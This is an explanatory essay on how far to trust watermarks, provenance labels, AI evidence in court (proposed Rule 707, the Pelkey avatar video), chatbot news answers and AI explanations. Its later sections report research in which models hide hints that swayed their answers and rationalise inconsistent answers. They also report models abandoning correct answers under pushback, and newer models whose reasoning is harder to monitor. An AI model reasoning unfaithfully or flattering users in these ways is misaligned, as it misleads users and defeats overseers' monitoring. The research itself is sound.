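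The watermark correctly showed that an AI tool had processed the file, but the note was wrong about what that meant. Earlier that month, the reporter Olivia Reingold had posted a picture of a woman in designer clothes at a Democratic candidate's election party. A Vanity Fair journalist's colleague thought the bag and shoes looked wrong, and Google's checking site found a watermark. Reingold said she had used ChatGPT only to brighten and sharpen the picture. If so, the woman was real, but the tool may have redrawn details of the bag and shoes, and a watermark on the whole image can't show which parts changed.

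This also gives people a way to discredit genuine recordings. An opponent could ask a chatbot to brighten someone else's authentic photograph, circulate the watermarked copy and cite the watermark as proof that the picture is fake. The photographer could answer by producing the original, as Khanna did, but only if they noticed the accusation and still had the file.

Text has no pixels in which to hide a pattern, but a program can watermark it by slightly favouring some words over others. The detector then tests whether those words appear too often. *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* (Rijo, 2026) reports that OpenAI's system catches about 80% of marked passages of 200 tokens, or roughly 150 English words, at a setting meant to flag only 1% of unmarked text by mistake. On those figures, a positive result is strong evidence that the text came from the tool,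 because marked text is about 80 times as likely as unmarked text to produce one. After someone changes a quarter of the words, the system catches only 17%. A negative result for edited text is therefore almost no evidence either way, since 83% of marked passages and 99% of unmarked ones produce it.

Automated detectors are less dependable because forgers keep changing software. In 2025 Chandra and colleagues tested detectors on Deepfake-Eval-2024, a collection of material that had circulated online in 2024. Open-source detectors that had done well on older research collections did much worse on it.

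### What OpenAI and Meta told the judges

In Boston on 15 October 2026, the committee considering draft Rule 901(c) heard from a panel on deepfakes. Brinsa reports that Shira Anderson, policy counsel at OpenAI, told the judges that AI images keep improving and that she did not believe there would be a scientific way to detect them. She said that every company runs its own watermarking system, so nobody can check all content in one place, and that these systems would improve but never be fully dependable. Devin Norder, a product management director at Meta, said that people cannot distinguish the output of recent models from authentic media, and that such output now takes little time or money to make.

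Both know the subject well. According to their biographies in the committee's agenda book, Anderson works with C2PA, and Norder has worked on Meta's watermarks, including how well they survive ordinary handling and deliberate attacks. They shared the panel with a forensic examiner and academic researchers, including Hany Farid.

Norder's claim is a little too strong, because viewers in experiments often do somewhat better than chance, but it is close enough for a judge deciding whether to rely on looking at a clip. Anderson's claim is a prediction about every method anyone might invent, and Brinsa rightly treats it as one. It also matters which kind of detection she meant. OpenAI's tool found the company's mark on Khanna's picture, so a company can recognise its own marked output even if nobody can identify fakes in general. But a forger can choose a program that adds no mark, or run an open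 model on their own computer, where they can often delete the code that adds it.

The committee's reporter, Daniel Capra, has proposed eight facts that could support a claim that a recording is fake, including missing metadata, inconsistent timestamps and a missing original file. By Brinsa's count, a person could see or hear at most two of the eight in the recording itself. If judges adopt this approach, lawyers will spend much of their time arguing about a file's history.

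### Do platforms pass the marks on?

Most people won't upload a picture to a checking site, so they depend on social networks to read the marks and display them. In October 2025 the Washington Post uploaded an AI video made with OpenAI's Sora, which attaches Content Credentials, to eight large platforms. Only YouTube told viewers that the video was not real, and it did so in the description, where few would look.

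Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, ran a larger test the same autumn. It published 516 AI-generated posts on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube, and the platforms correctly labelled only about 30% of them.

If that rate were typical, a missing label would be weak evidence that a picture was real, because platforms would leave 70% of AI pictures unlabelled, along with nearly all the real ones. Someone who was 80% confident that a picture was real should become only about 85% confident on seeing no label. Both tests took place before the European labelling duties began, so platforms may label more AI pictures now, but viewers would need a recent figure to know how much to infer from a missing label.

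### What labels do to belief

People seem to infer too much from a missing label. *Security Benefits and Side Effects of Labeling AI-Generated Images*, a 2025 paper by Höltervennhoff and colleagues, included an experiment with more than 1,300 people in the United States and Europe. Labels made participants less inclined to believe false claims that came with AI images, as intended, but also true ones. When other images had labels, participants were more inclined to believe false claims that came with real, unlabelled photographs. Someone who puts a misleading caption on an old photograph could therefore benefit from an accurate labelling system.

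*The Implied Truth Effect* (Pennycook, Bear, Collins and Rand, 2020) found something similar with headlines. When no headlines had warnings, participants were willing to share 29.8% of the false ones. When some false headlines had warnings, participants were willing to share 16.1% of those and 36.2% of the false headlines without warnings.

Whether warnings help overall therefore depends on how many false items they reach. If half the false headlines had warnings, people would share about 26% of all false headlines, fewer than if none had warnings. If only 30% had warnings, the rate in Indicator's audit, people would share about 30%, roughly the same as with no warnings. This assumes both effects stay the same size, though readers who see few warnings probably infer less from their absence. Warnings that a headline is false may also affect people differently from labels saying AI made a picture.

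Pennycook and colleagues found that also marking true headlines as verified was a partial remedy. Willingness to share the unmarked false ones fell to 26.9%, presumably because readers no longer assumed that somebody had checked and approved a headline without a mark. Content Credentials could work the same way by marking genuine pictures as well as AI-generated ones.

But a broken provenance record can make people doubt an honest picture. Feng and colleagues (2023) showed 595 social media users in Britain and the United States a feed with provenance information. The information helped them doubt deceptive pictures and videos, but when a record was marked incomplete or invalid, some participants also disbelieved honest ones. The flood photographer could lose credibility this way because a colleague cropped her picture in a program that broke its record.

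### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires companies to mark AI-generated images, sound, video and text so that software can identify them. People who use AI professionally to make deepfakes must also disclose it, with lighter rules for art and satire. Article 50 has imposed these duties since 2 August 2026; Mills (2026) also gives August as the start in *Deepfake Laws Fracture as AI Giants Pledge Self-Regulation*. Companies have phased in the marks on text. In October, according to Rijo, OpenAI was letting business customers opt in and planned to mark ChatGPT's text in the EU within weeks. OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* described text watermarking as still an early technology with significant limitations.

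The Act exempts tools that only assist with standard editing or don't substantially change what the user supplied. That probably covers brightening a photograph, but a chatbot may watermark the whole image anyway. Similarly, a student's own essay might carry a watermark because a chatbot corrected the grammar. Techdirt's *The EU Wanted A Deepfake Detector. It Got An AI Scarlet Letter* (2026) reported that many people were upset when Anthropic explained its text watermark, although Google already seemed to be doing something similar.

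China's rules, in force since 1 September 2025, put more of the work on platforms. AI services must add a label that people can notice and a hidden one in the file's metadata. Platforms must look for the hidden label and, if they find it, tell users that the content is AI-generated. If the hidden label is missing but the uploader says AI made the content, the platform must label it as possibly AI-generated. If there is neither a hidden label nor a declaration but the platform detects signs of AI, it must label the content as suspected AI-generated. These three grades are closer to calibrated scepticism than a single label is, at least if people notice the difference between them.

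California has legislated against removing provenance data. Under a 2025 amendment to its AI Transparency Act, duties for large AI providers start on 2 August 2026. From January 2027 large platforms must let users see provenance data and may not knowingly remove it, and from January 2028 makers of new cameras and phones must offer to embed it. However, American labelling laws can be overturned in court. Mills reports that by September 2026 federal courts had struck down deepfake laws in Montana, California and Hawaii on free speech grounds.

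None of these laws does much to stop an anonymous forger using a program that adds no watermark or label. They mostly affect companies and users who were not trying to deceive anyone. If honest users label their output and forgers don't, an unlabelled fake may look more convincing than before.

### Who would be believed less?

The legal scholar Riana Pfefferkorn worries about people whose cameras can't sign their pictures. In Starling Lab's *This Isn't Our First Rodeo* (2026), she contrasts owners of $9,000 cameras that support the C2PA standard with people who have ordinary smartphones, and expects the system to widen existing gaps in who gets believed. Lawyers could also encourage jurors to distrust pictures without credentials, and jurors' prejudices about the person offering a picture might then add to that distrust.

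The price gap has already narrowed. Google's Pixel 10, a phone released in 2025 for under a tenth of that sum, signs every photograph its camera app takes. But wider adoption also leaves people without such devices worse off. C2PA answers "Maybe" when asked whether people should distrust media without credentials. It can't be more definite because the answer depends on how common credentials are. Suppose, for illustration, that 5% of genuine photographs and 0.1% of fakes have valid credentials. Someone who was 80% confident that a photograph was genuine should drop only to 79% on finding that it has none. If 90% of genuine photographs had credentials instead, that person's confidence should drop to about 29%.

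Missing credentials are a reasonable ground for suspicion when a picture is said to come from a news agency that signs everything, but not when a teenager films a beating from a bus stop on an old phone. Genuine videos from that phone never have credentials, so their absence is no evidence that this one is fake. Viewers and jurors need to ask how often this kind of device signs its recordings, which is harder than looking for a badge. To show that the video is genuine, the teenager may do better to keep the phone and find another passenger who filmed the same thing.

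Dissidents whose phones can sign video may still have good reason not to use the feature, since a record of the time, place and device could help the police find them. C2PA gives the example of someone who films police violence at a protest and sends the signed video to a human rights organisation. The organisation checks that the video meets the criteria for evidence and removes the details that identify the person who filmed it. C2PA expects the verified record to make a court more likely to admit the video. Removing those details protects the witness, but the court then has to trust the organisation, and a dissident whom no organisation will help is left with an unsigned video.

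## Should statements and evidence produced by AI be trusted like a witness or like an instrument?

A watermark can show that a chatbot wrote an answer, but not that the answer is true. An unforged answer with a complete and accurate record of its origin may still name a dead man as the current pope.

The comparison with photographs still partly holds. People rely on AI answers to avoid the effort of checking, and a machine seems to have no stake in the matter, which scientists also liked about photographs. As in the bribery example, an answer is weaker evidence if the same system would often have given it when it was false.

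Cameras and chatbots produce false results for different reasons. A camera records a clock dial because light from the dial reached the plate, so someone has to interfere for the picture to show a different time. The language model behind a chatbot builds a sentence by calculating which words are likely to come next, given the question, its training and any documents it has looked up. It produces true and false sentences in the same way, so an examiner may find no trace of tampering in a false one.

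When an AI system makes a mistake, there is also no forger whose motives a reader could consider. Forgers rarely bother with dull subjects, but an AI system can easily get a date, a page number or the name of an obscure court case wrong. A reader who doubts only sensational or convenient answers will miss these mistakes.

### Two sets of checks

Courts and ordinary people check witnesses in one way and instruments in another. Both sets of checks run into trouble with AI.

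| Check | On a person or device | On an AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Oath and punishment | A witness who lies can go to prison | Nobody can punish the program, only its maker or user |
| Reputation | People stop believing a known liar | The company has a reputation, but its next model may behave differently |
| Cross-examination | A lawyer looks for gaps and contradictions | A user can ask more questions, but the program may abandon a correct answer |
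| Validation | Testers compare readings with known values | This works for a narrow task, but not for every question a chatbot might receive |
| Known error rate | It stays similar in similar conditions | It can change with the subject and the wording |
| Maintenance | A technician recalibrates the device | The company may change the system without users noticing |

Sharma and colleagues tested a simple form of cross-examination in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023). AI assistants often backed down from correct answers when a user expressed doubt and asked whether they were sure. Newer systems may be steadier, but if a system backs down even when it is right, its doing so is poor evidence that an answer was wrong.

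An examiner can, however, put the same question to a thousand fresh copies of a program, change one detail at a time and count the wrong answers, which no lawyer can do with a witness. This procedure validates the program as an instrument, even though the questions resemble cross-examination.

### Can a machine testify?

Philosophers who deny that AI can give testimony often argue, as Moran does, that testimony needs a speaker who takes responsibility for its truth. A chatbot can print an apology for a mistake, but it has no standing to lose. Hicks, Humphries and Slater go further in *ChatGPT is bullshit* (2024), calling the program's output bullshit in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense of speech that is indifferent to truth. A liar, by contrast, has to keep track of the truth to hide it. Their description is less apt for a program trained to give correct answers than for one that only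 continues text.

Others think that responsibility and sincerity matter less. Jennifer Lackey imagined a teacher who rejects evolution for religious reasons but teaches it accurately because her job requires it. Her pupils seem to learn about evolution from her, although she doesn't believe what she tells them. If reliable statements can pass on knowledge even when the speaker doesn't believe them, an AI system's statements might do so too.

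Billy Wheeler, in *Reliabilism and the Testimony of Robots* (2020), argues that testifiers, unlike instruments, can deceive, and that some robots count as testifiers because people can design them to deceive. This criterion seems too broad, because a shopkeeper can also rig a scale to read heavy, and we would blame the shopkeeper for the deception.

Two other views fall in between. Ori Freiman and Boaz Miller call some machine output *quasi-assertion* because people design it to work like a statement and hold it to similar standards, though the machine cannot take responsibility for it. Eamon Duede's *Instruments, agents, and artificial intelligence* (2022) argues that scientists' reasons for relying on AI cannot be reduced to their reasons for trusting either instruments or experts. Scientists trust a telescope partly because they understand how it works, but they often lack that kind of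 understanding of a large neural network.

Whether AI output is called testimony or an instrument reading matters less than whether anyone can check it. Goldberg's point that people who use a thermometer rely on those who build and maintain it also applies to chatbots, whether or not their answers count as testimony. In *Machine Testimony* (2017), the law professor Andrea Roth argued that when a machine's output amounts to a claim about the world, the opposing side needs ways to test the machine's credibility, such as access to its design and its earlier outputs. She later advised the American judges who tried to write a rule along these lines.

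### Rule 707 and the person who pressed the button

Suppose police run a still from a shop camera through face-recognition software, which names a suspect. If an expert relies on the match in court, Rule 702, the federal rule on expert testimony, requires a judge to examine the methods behind it. But the prosecution might instead call an officer who ran the software without knowing how it works. Rule 702 doesn't clearly apply to the printout in that case, because no expert is presenting it.

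Proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707 would close this gap. The version that the committee revised in May 2026, which Furman reproduces, applies to AI output that would count as expert testimony if a person gave it. The side offering the output must show that it

1. will help the judge or jury,
2. is based on sufficient facts or data,
3. comes from reliable principles and methods, and
4. reflects a reliable application of those methods to the case.

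That side must also give notice and normally provide an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the result. In exceptional circumstances, a judge could accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests with a low error rate. The rule would not cover facts that courts already accept without proof. The committee's reporter, Daniel Capra, gave distances from Google Maps as an example.

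One question in the draft's explanatory note is whether testers validated the system in conditions like those of the case. Suppose that, with clear photographs, the software reports a match for 95% of pairs showing the same person and 1% of pairs showing different people. The likelihood ratio of a match is then 95. If blurred shop footage raises the rate of false matches to 10% and leaves the rate of true matches unchanged, the ratio falls to 9.5. An officer who knows only how to operate the software can't tell the jury which ratio applies.

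These are mostly checks for an instrument, but the note also borrows from the treatment of witnesses. It suggests that an opponent might attack AI output by showing that the system had earlier given inconsistent results. It also concedes that "the inability to cross-examine is a concern" and advises judges to consider warning jurors that machines make mistakes. If nobody can explain how a system reached its result, a judge should usually exclude that result, unless an expert can show how the developers trained the system and that it seldom errs.

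The committee had published an earlier version for comment in August 2025. Of the 59 comments received by the deadline, three supported it without reservation, 27 supported it with changes and 27 opposed it. The American College of Trial Lawyers endorsed the rule because AI output often works like expert testimony. The Washington Legal Foundation shared the aim but thought the text would let in more unreliable evidence (*In re Proposed Rule of Evidence 707*, 2026). The first version had covered all "machine-generated" evidence except the output of "simple scientific instruments". Many commenters found the first phrase too broad and the second too vague, so the revised draft uses neither.

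The Justice Department opposed any version of Rule 707. According to the law firm Proskauer, the department believed that Rule 702 already covered AI evidence and that the new rule addressed speculative future needs. At the May meeting, its representative, Elizabeth Shapiro, added that judges could use their general power to manage how lawyers present evidence. She also worried that the rule would apply to familiar technologies that combine AI with other software, and that judges would disagree about which to exempt.

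Nicole Owens, a federal public defender from Idaho, replied that defenders were already seeing AI evidence offered without experts. Her example was Cellebrite, software that police use to copy the contents of phones. She accepted that a plain copy may need no expert, but said that an AI tool that infers from the copied messages who matters to whom is doing an analyst's work. Roth agreed, and said that a judge can now admit such a conclusion through an ordinary witness without examining it under Rule 702.

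Prosecutors often offer this kind of evidence and defenders have to answer it, so both sides have an interest here. The defenders' distinction is still more convincing. Anyone can compare a copied message with the phone, but a finding that one contact is a gang's leader depends on a method that somebody has to defend. A survey of trial lawyers could settle much of the department's claim that the problem has yet to arrive. That claim is easier to test than the similar one about deepfakes, because lawyers openly offer this material as AI output.

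In May the committee decided not to publish the revised draft of Rule 707, and agreed unanimously to discuss it at an October symposium that also considered deepfakes. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that any version was more than three years from taking effect. By November officials seemed close to shelving the project, so the officer who operated the machine can still testify.

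### Christopher Pelkey's forgiveness

In 2021 Gabriel Horcasitas shot and killed Christopher Pelkey, 37, in a road-rage confrontation in Chandler, Arizona. A jury convicted Horcasitas of manslaughter. At the sentencing hearing in 2025, ten people spoke in support of Pelkey, and then his family played an AI video of him. According to NPR's *After an Arizona man was shot, an AI video of him addresses*, the figure in the video first said it was a version of Pelkey "recreated through AI". It then thanked those who had spoken and told Horcasitas, "I believe in forgiveness."

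Pelkey's sister, Stacey Wales, had written the words. Viewers were told in the video how it was made, so it was not a fabricated recording in the sense used here, and the judge, Todd Lang, plainly knew what he was watching. The Associated Press reported that he told the family, "you allowed Chris to speak from his heart as you saw it". But he also said that he loved the AI, that the forgiveness felt genuine, and that he hadn't heard Pelkey ask for the maximum sentence. He then imposed the maximum, 10.5 years, though the prosecution had asked for nine years by one account and nine and a half by another.

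On 30 September 2026 the Arizona Court of Appeals upheld the conviction in *State v. Horcasitas* but threw out the sentence. The state and the victim's family had argued that an AI video of the victim, Pelkey, was clearly his sister's work and no different from other videos shown at sentencing hearings, according to Mealey's *Admissibility Of AI Video Of Homicide Victim At Issue In Arizona Appeal* (2026). The state also called the video reliable because Pelkey and his sister had been close, and because it agreed with something he had written, which his brother read to the court.

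The three judges rejected this in an opinion that Bot Mutiny's *AI Victim Video Voids Arizona Manslaughter Sentence* (2026) quotes at length. They wrote that the thoughts in the video came from "the imaginings of the victim's sister" and that it "erases the interpretive distance" between what a family believes and what the victim would have said. The figure had called itself a true representation of Pelkey, and "[n]o disclaimer could cure that error." The real footage of Pelkey in the same video was acceptable, as *AI gave manslaughter victim a voice but made his killer’s sentencing unfair* (Brown, 2026) also notes.

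The court is right that the statement was Wales's. If she had said that her brother would have forgiven his killer, the judge could have weighed it as a grieving sister's opinion. The video instead presented that opinion as Pelkey's own words. Nobody could question Pelkey about them, and no validation test could check whether he would have forgiven his killer. The actors on The March of Time had similarly given Roosevelt invented lines, but he was alive and could object.

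The finding that the video harmed Horcasitas is harder to accept. His lawyer had not objected at the hearing, so he had to meet a demanding test, and the judges admitted that the record didn't show precisely how the video had affected the sentence. The video may have made the crime seem worse by making Pelkey more sympathetic, though its plea for forgiveness ought to have helped Horcasitas. The defence had argued that Pelkey started the confrontation, and Horcasitas's lawyer told Good Morning America that the judge heard from a "kinder, more gentle" Pelkey.

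Gault (2026), in *Her AI-Generated Video Swayed the Judge*, quotes Wales's reaction that "Chris’ sentiment does not change". Wales is prepared to read the same words herself at the new hearing, where the judge would be able to see the person presenting them.

### Do people trust AI answers as much as they should?

Outside court, most people get AI's statements from chatbots, where no judge examines the method. In October 2025 the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC published *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, an audit by 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries. Their journalists asked the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity questions about the news and graded about 3,000 answers.

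They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. Serious sourcing faults, such as missing or misleading attributions, affected 31% of answers, and major inaccuracies, including invented details and outdated facts, affected 20%. Some answers still named Francis as pope weeks after his death. Gemini had significant problems in 76% of its answers, largely because of its sourcing. A good instrument shows when a reading is out of range, but the assistants declined to answer only about 0.5% of the questions.

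The 45% can include accurate answers with bad citations, so it is not a rate of false answers. The broadcasters also compete with chatbots for readers, and they chose questions about news, where facts change quickly. The answers date from May and June 2025, so the figures can't be assumed to hold for the assistants of late 2026. They still show how much error rates differ between assistants, a difference that is lost when people ask whether to trust "AI" in general.

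In a companion survey for the BBC, just over a third of British adults, and almost half of those under 35, said they trusted AI to produce accurate summaries of the news. Even combined with the audit, this doesn't establish that young people are too trusting, because someone who trusts summaries in general may still check the ones that matter. The survey also can't show whether people trusted the better assistants more.

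Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries for *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (2025) and found that 46% were willing to trust AI systems. Yet 66% of employees who used AI at work said they had relied on its output without evaluating it, and 56% said they had made mistakes in their work because of AI. In the 17 countries that the team had also surveyed before ChatGPT's release in late 2022, trust in AI had fallen while use had grown.

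If trust followed reliability, it should probably have risen over those years, because the systems improved a great deal. The fall doesn't prove that people misjudged the systems' accuracy, since they may have been thinking of different systems in the two surveys, or worrying about jobs and privacy. As with the Munich newspaper readers, what people said about trust and what they did went in opposite directions.

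In *What large language models know and what people think they know* (2025), Steyvers and colleagues asked participants how likely each of a model's answers was to be correct. With the model's usual wording, participants overestimated its accuracy. Longer answers made them more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. When the researchers changed the wording to reflect the model's confidence, as measured by its internal probabilities, participants were better at judging whether its answers were correct.

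The last result is encouraging because it suggests that people can adjust their trust when given a useful signal. Usually they have only the text to judge by, and a chatbot can write a false answer as smoothly as a true one. The evidence so far, mostly on models that companies have since replaced, gives little reason to think that public reliance closely follows measured reliability.

### Somebody to hold responsible

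Trust in recordings held up best where someone could vouch for them and had something to lose by vouching falsely. That lesson also applies to AI, even though the program can't take an oath or lose a job.

Courts have begun to hold people and companies responsible for what their AI systems produce. In 2022 Air Canada's chatbot told a customer, Jake Moffatt, that he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight. The airline's policy did not allow this. When he sought the money, the airline suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. A tribunal in British Columbia rejected this argument in 2024 and ordered the airline to pay. Arizona Mirror's *Arizona Court of Appeals* reports that the state's appeal judges have taken a similar position, warning that courts can punish anyone who files documents citing cases an AI system invented, even if they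 did not intend to mislead.

An AI figure can also be harmless when it speaks for someone who can be held accountable. Arizona's Supreme Court uses AI-generated presenters to announce its decisions in online videos, and it publishes each opinion so that anyone can check the video against it. "It’s our voice in better-looking people," the chief justice, Ann Timmer, told Phoenix New Times. Pelkey was dead when his avatar was made, so he could not confirm that it spoke for him.

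Whoever vouches for an AI system's output needs to have checked the answer or to know how often the system is wrong on questions of that kind, which is roughly what Rule 707 would require of an expert. A name alone isn't enough, because the officer who pressed the button can honestly swear under oath to a match without knowing whether it is any good. Mumler's customers were also sincere when they vouched for his photographs.

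Responsibility also has to fall on someone who can prevent the mistakes. Moffatt had lost a specific sum and could sue for it, but hardly anyone will sue over a wrong answer about the pope. In the BBC's survey, people blamed news organisations as well as AI companies for errors in AI summaries of the news. A broadcaster can therefore lose trust over an error it never published, even though it cannot correct the AI system that made it.

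## When is an explanation given by an AI worth believing?

Someone who can't tell whether an AI system's answer is right may ask for its reasons. Suppose a bank's software recommends refusing a loan and explains that the applicant's credit history is too short. That explanation is *plausible* if a short history is a sensible reason to refuse, but it is *faithful* only if the short history produced the recommendation. If her postcode produced it instead, she could spend two years building up a credit history and the bank would still turn her down.

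Readers don't always need a faithful explanation. When a chatbot explains that 91 is not prime because 7 × 13 = 91, anyone can check the multiplication, so it doesn't matter how the program reached its answer. Faithfulness matters when readers can't check the reasons themselves, or when they want to know how the system will treat the next case.

### Slipping a hint into the question

Many AI models write out their reasoning, known as a *chain of thought*, before they answer. It looks like a record of how the model reached its answer. The usual test of whether it is one works like this:

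1. Researchers put a multiple-choice question to the model and note the answer.
2. They ask the same question again with a hint, such as a remark that a professor thinks the answer is C.
3. If the answer changes to C, the hint probably caused the change, though researchers have to allow for answers that change by chance.
4. They look for any mention of the hint in the chain of thought.

The researchers planted the cause, so they know one thing that a faithful explanation ought to contain.

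*Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, a 2023 paper by Miles Turpin and colleagues, reported an early test of this kind. It used GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0, both long obsolete. One of the hints was a pattern in which (A) was the correct answer to every worked example before the question. Hints lowered accuracy by as much as 36%. The researchers read 426 explanations for answers that a hint had swayed, and only one mentioned the hint.

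One question was whether a sentence about the footballer Wayne Rooney shooting from "outside the eighteen" was plausible. Without the pattern, the AI correctly treated the phrase as a football term. When the pattern favoured the other answer, the AI said the phrase was uncommon in football and probably referred to a yard line in another sport. A reader who didn't follow football could have accepted either explanation.

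In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) altered models' written reasoning, for example by inserting mistakes, to see whether the answers changed. If breaking an essential step doesn't change the answer, that step can't have contributed much to it. The models' answers depended heavily on the written reasoning in some tasks and very little in others. On most tasks, larger models produced less faithful reasoning.

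AI models can also give unfaithful reasoning when nobody has planted a hint. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) tested models with pairs of opposite questions, such as whether X is bigger than Y and whether Y is bigger than X. If a model answers yes to both, at least one of its arguments is wrong, even if each looks sensible alone. The researchers found this kind of rationalisation in 13% of pairs for GPT-4o-mini, but in only 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet when it wrote out its reasoning at length first.

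The same Claude model did much worse at disclosing its use of hints. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested it and the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 with six kinds of hint, ranging from a user's opinion to an answer supposedly obtained through unauthorised access. When a hint changed the answer, Claude mentioned it in its reasoning 25% of the time on average, and R1 did so 39% of the time. The chains of thought that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that included it, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions.

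*Lie to Me* (2026) reports a similar test on open-weight models, which anyone can download. Their reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% or 82.6% of cases, depending on which classifier scored the texts. It can be hard to decide what counts as acknowledging the hint, because a chain of thought might note that a professor favours C and then argue for C on other grounds, without conceding that the professor's opinion made the difference. These figures are higher than those from 2025, but they don't show that reasoning has become more faithful, because the models and the scoring both differ.

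*Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) is more pessimistic. The models it covers rarely mentioned hints unprompted, though they usually acknowledged them when asked directly. Models told to report hints did so more often, but they also reported hints that weren't there, much as suspicious viewers catch more fakes but also call real videos fake. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) adds that a model's chain of thought can mention an influence that its final answer leaves out, so someone who reads only the answer may miss it.

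### What silence about a hint is worth

A chain of thought that doesn't mention an influence is some evidence that the influence played no part. The evidence is stronger the more often the model's reasoning mentions influences that did affect its answers. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 30% chance that a customer's stated opinion swayed an answer, and finds no mention of the opinion in the reasoning. If the reasoning mentions such influences 25% of the time when they affect an answer, the auditor should lower the estimate only to about 24%. If it mentions them 80% of the time, the auditor should lower it to about 8%. Both figures assume that the reasoning never lists an opinion as an influence when it had no effect.

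Hint tests may make explanations look worse than they are. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint, since any short account of a huge computation has to leave things out. That is a fair use of "faithful", but an explanation that left out the loan applicant's postcode wouldn't help her if the bank's software had used it to decide.

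A stronger defence is that the hints in these tests are usually easy to use. A model can copy a professor's answer, for example, without writing out any reasoning. In 2025 the evaluation group METR used hints so complicated that models could hardly use them without working through them in writing, and the written reasoning nearly always revealed the hint. On this evidence, a chain of thought is most informative when the model couldn't do the work without it.

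A model's chain of thought may be becoming a less reliable guide to how it reached its answer. Lindsey, who works on Anthropic's interpretability team, reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without putting its reasoning into words. Lindsey also cites OpenAI's finding that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Readers who learned in 2025 how much to rely on a chain of thought may now be relying on it too much.

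### Do explanations help readers catch wrong answers?

An unfaithful explanation could still be useful if it helped people notice a wrong answer, but experiments suggest that explanations often just make people more likely to agree with the AI. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), Sunnie Kim and colleagues had 308 people answer factual questions with the help of AI responses. Explanations made participants rely more on both correct and incorrect responses. Participants relied less on the incorrect ones when these came with sources or when the explanation contradicted itself.

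The sources let readers check the answer elsewhere, and the contradictions gave them a reason to doubt it without leaving the page. But a false explanation can be free of contradictions, so looking for them works best against careless mistakes, like looking for extra fingers in a picture.

Valdemar Danry and colleagues (2025) tested deliberately deceptive explanations on 589 people judging news headlines. False explanations were more effective than wrong verdicts without reasons at making people believe false headlines and doubt true ones. The deceptive explanations were also more persuasive than honest ones, but they were less persuasive when their logic was invalid.

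An AI's explanations can improve people's accuracy on average but make some of the AI's mistakes harder to catch. In an experiment that Chenglei Si and colleagues published in 2024, 80 people judged factual claims. They were right about 59% of the time unaided, 74% with explanations from ChatGPT and 73% with passages from Wikipedia. The explanations also saved time. But on the claims that ChatGPT had explained wrongly, people who read its explanations were right only 35% of the time, compared with 54% for those who read the passages.

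Explanations seem to help more when checking them is much easier than solving the problem. Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) gave people mazes and an AI's suggestion for the correct exit. In difficult mazes, highlighting the route made people less likely to accept a wrong exit, because seeing whether a line crosses a wall is easier than solving the maze. A paragraph about why the exit was correct would not have let them check it this way. The route can help even if it doesn't reflect how the AI chose the exit.

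### Proofs that a program can check

Mathematics has the best check of this kind. Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical statements and proofs, and its software tests whether every step follows from the rules, regardless of how confident or elegant the explanation sounds.

OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an internal model on 6 October 2026, with solutions to or progress on 372 mathematical problems. A day later it withdrew three. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that a sign error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two depended on.

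Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, reports that about 45% of the manuscripts came with some Lean code and that none of the withdrawn ones did. This is weak evidence for machine checking because all three withdrawals came from one mistake. If that mistake was equally likely to occur in any of the manuscripts, it had about a 55% chance of occurring in one without Lean code. The better argument for machine checking is that Lean would have rejected the faulty step.

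Lean checks that a proof establishes a formal statement, but somebody still has to make sure it is the right statement. Fermat's Last Theorem, for example, says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Xena gives a two-line Lean version that looks right but is false, because Lean's natural numbers include zero and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean accepts this version as a meaningful statement but won't accept a proof of it. A mistake that made the statement too easy to prove would be harder to notice, because Lean could correctly approve a proof of something less interesting than the theorem.

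Readers may also assume that Lean has checked more than it has. For about 38 of OpenAI's 290 theorems with Lean code, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem, and OpenAI never said that it did. Manuscript 194 presents a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem posed in 1960, but its Lean code covers only Corollary 5.4, which is an impressive result but not the full conjecture. Someone who saw only that the paper came with Lean code could assume that the whole proof had been checked, just as users who found a watermark on Ro Khanna's photograph took the whole picture for a fake.

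Checking the statement of a formally proved theorem can be a lot of work. The company Axiom recently produced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem famous for its long proof. The definitions needed to understand the statement take up about 5,600 lines, and Xena's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the key ones carefully. The author suggests that the strongest evidence that the statement is correct is that the proof succeeded.

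Even running the check can be difficult. Anthropic's Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem had 13 million lines, and the author's computer ran out of memory trying to process it. Anthropic had to lend him a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. Lean itself has had a soundness bug, a fault that could let it accept a false proof.

Mathematicians who use Lean therefore still rely on the people who maintain it and on whoever checked the definitions, but they don't have to trust the AI's reasoning. The remaining checks are also public. Two mathematicians who disagree about a definition can read the same lines, and anyone with a large enough computer can run the proof again.

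### Research reports and missing failures

No program can fully check a report on an AI experiment. Software can check whether the code runs and whether the numbers in a table match the results, but not whether the method is new, the comparison is fair or the report leaves out most of the attempts.

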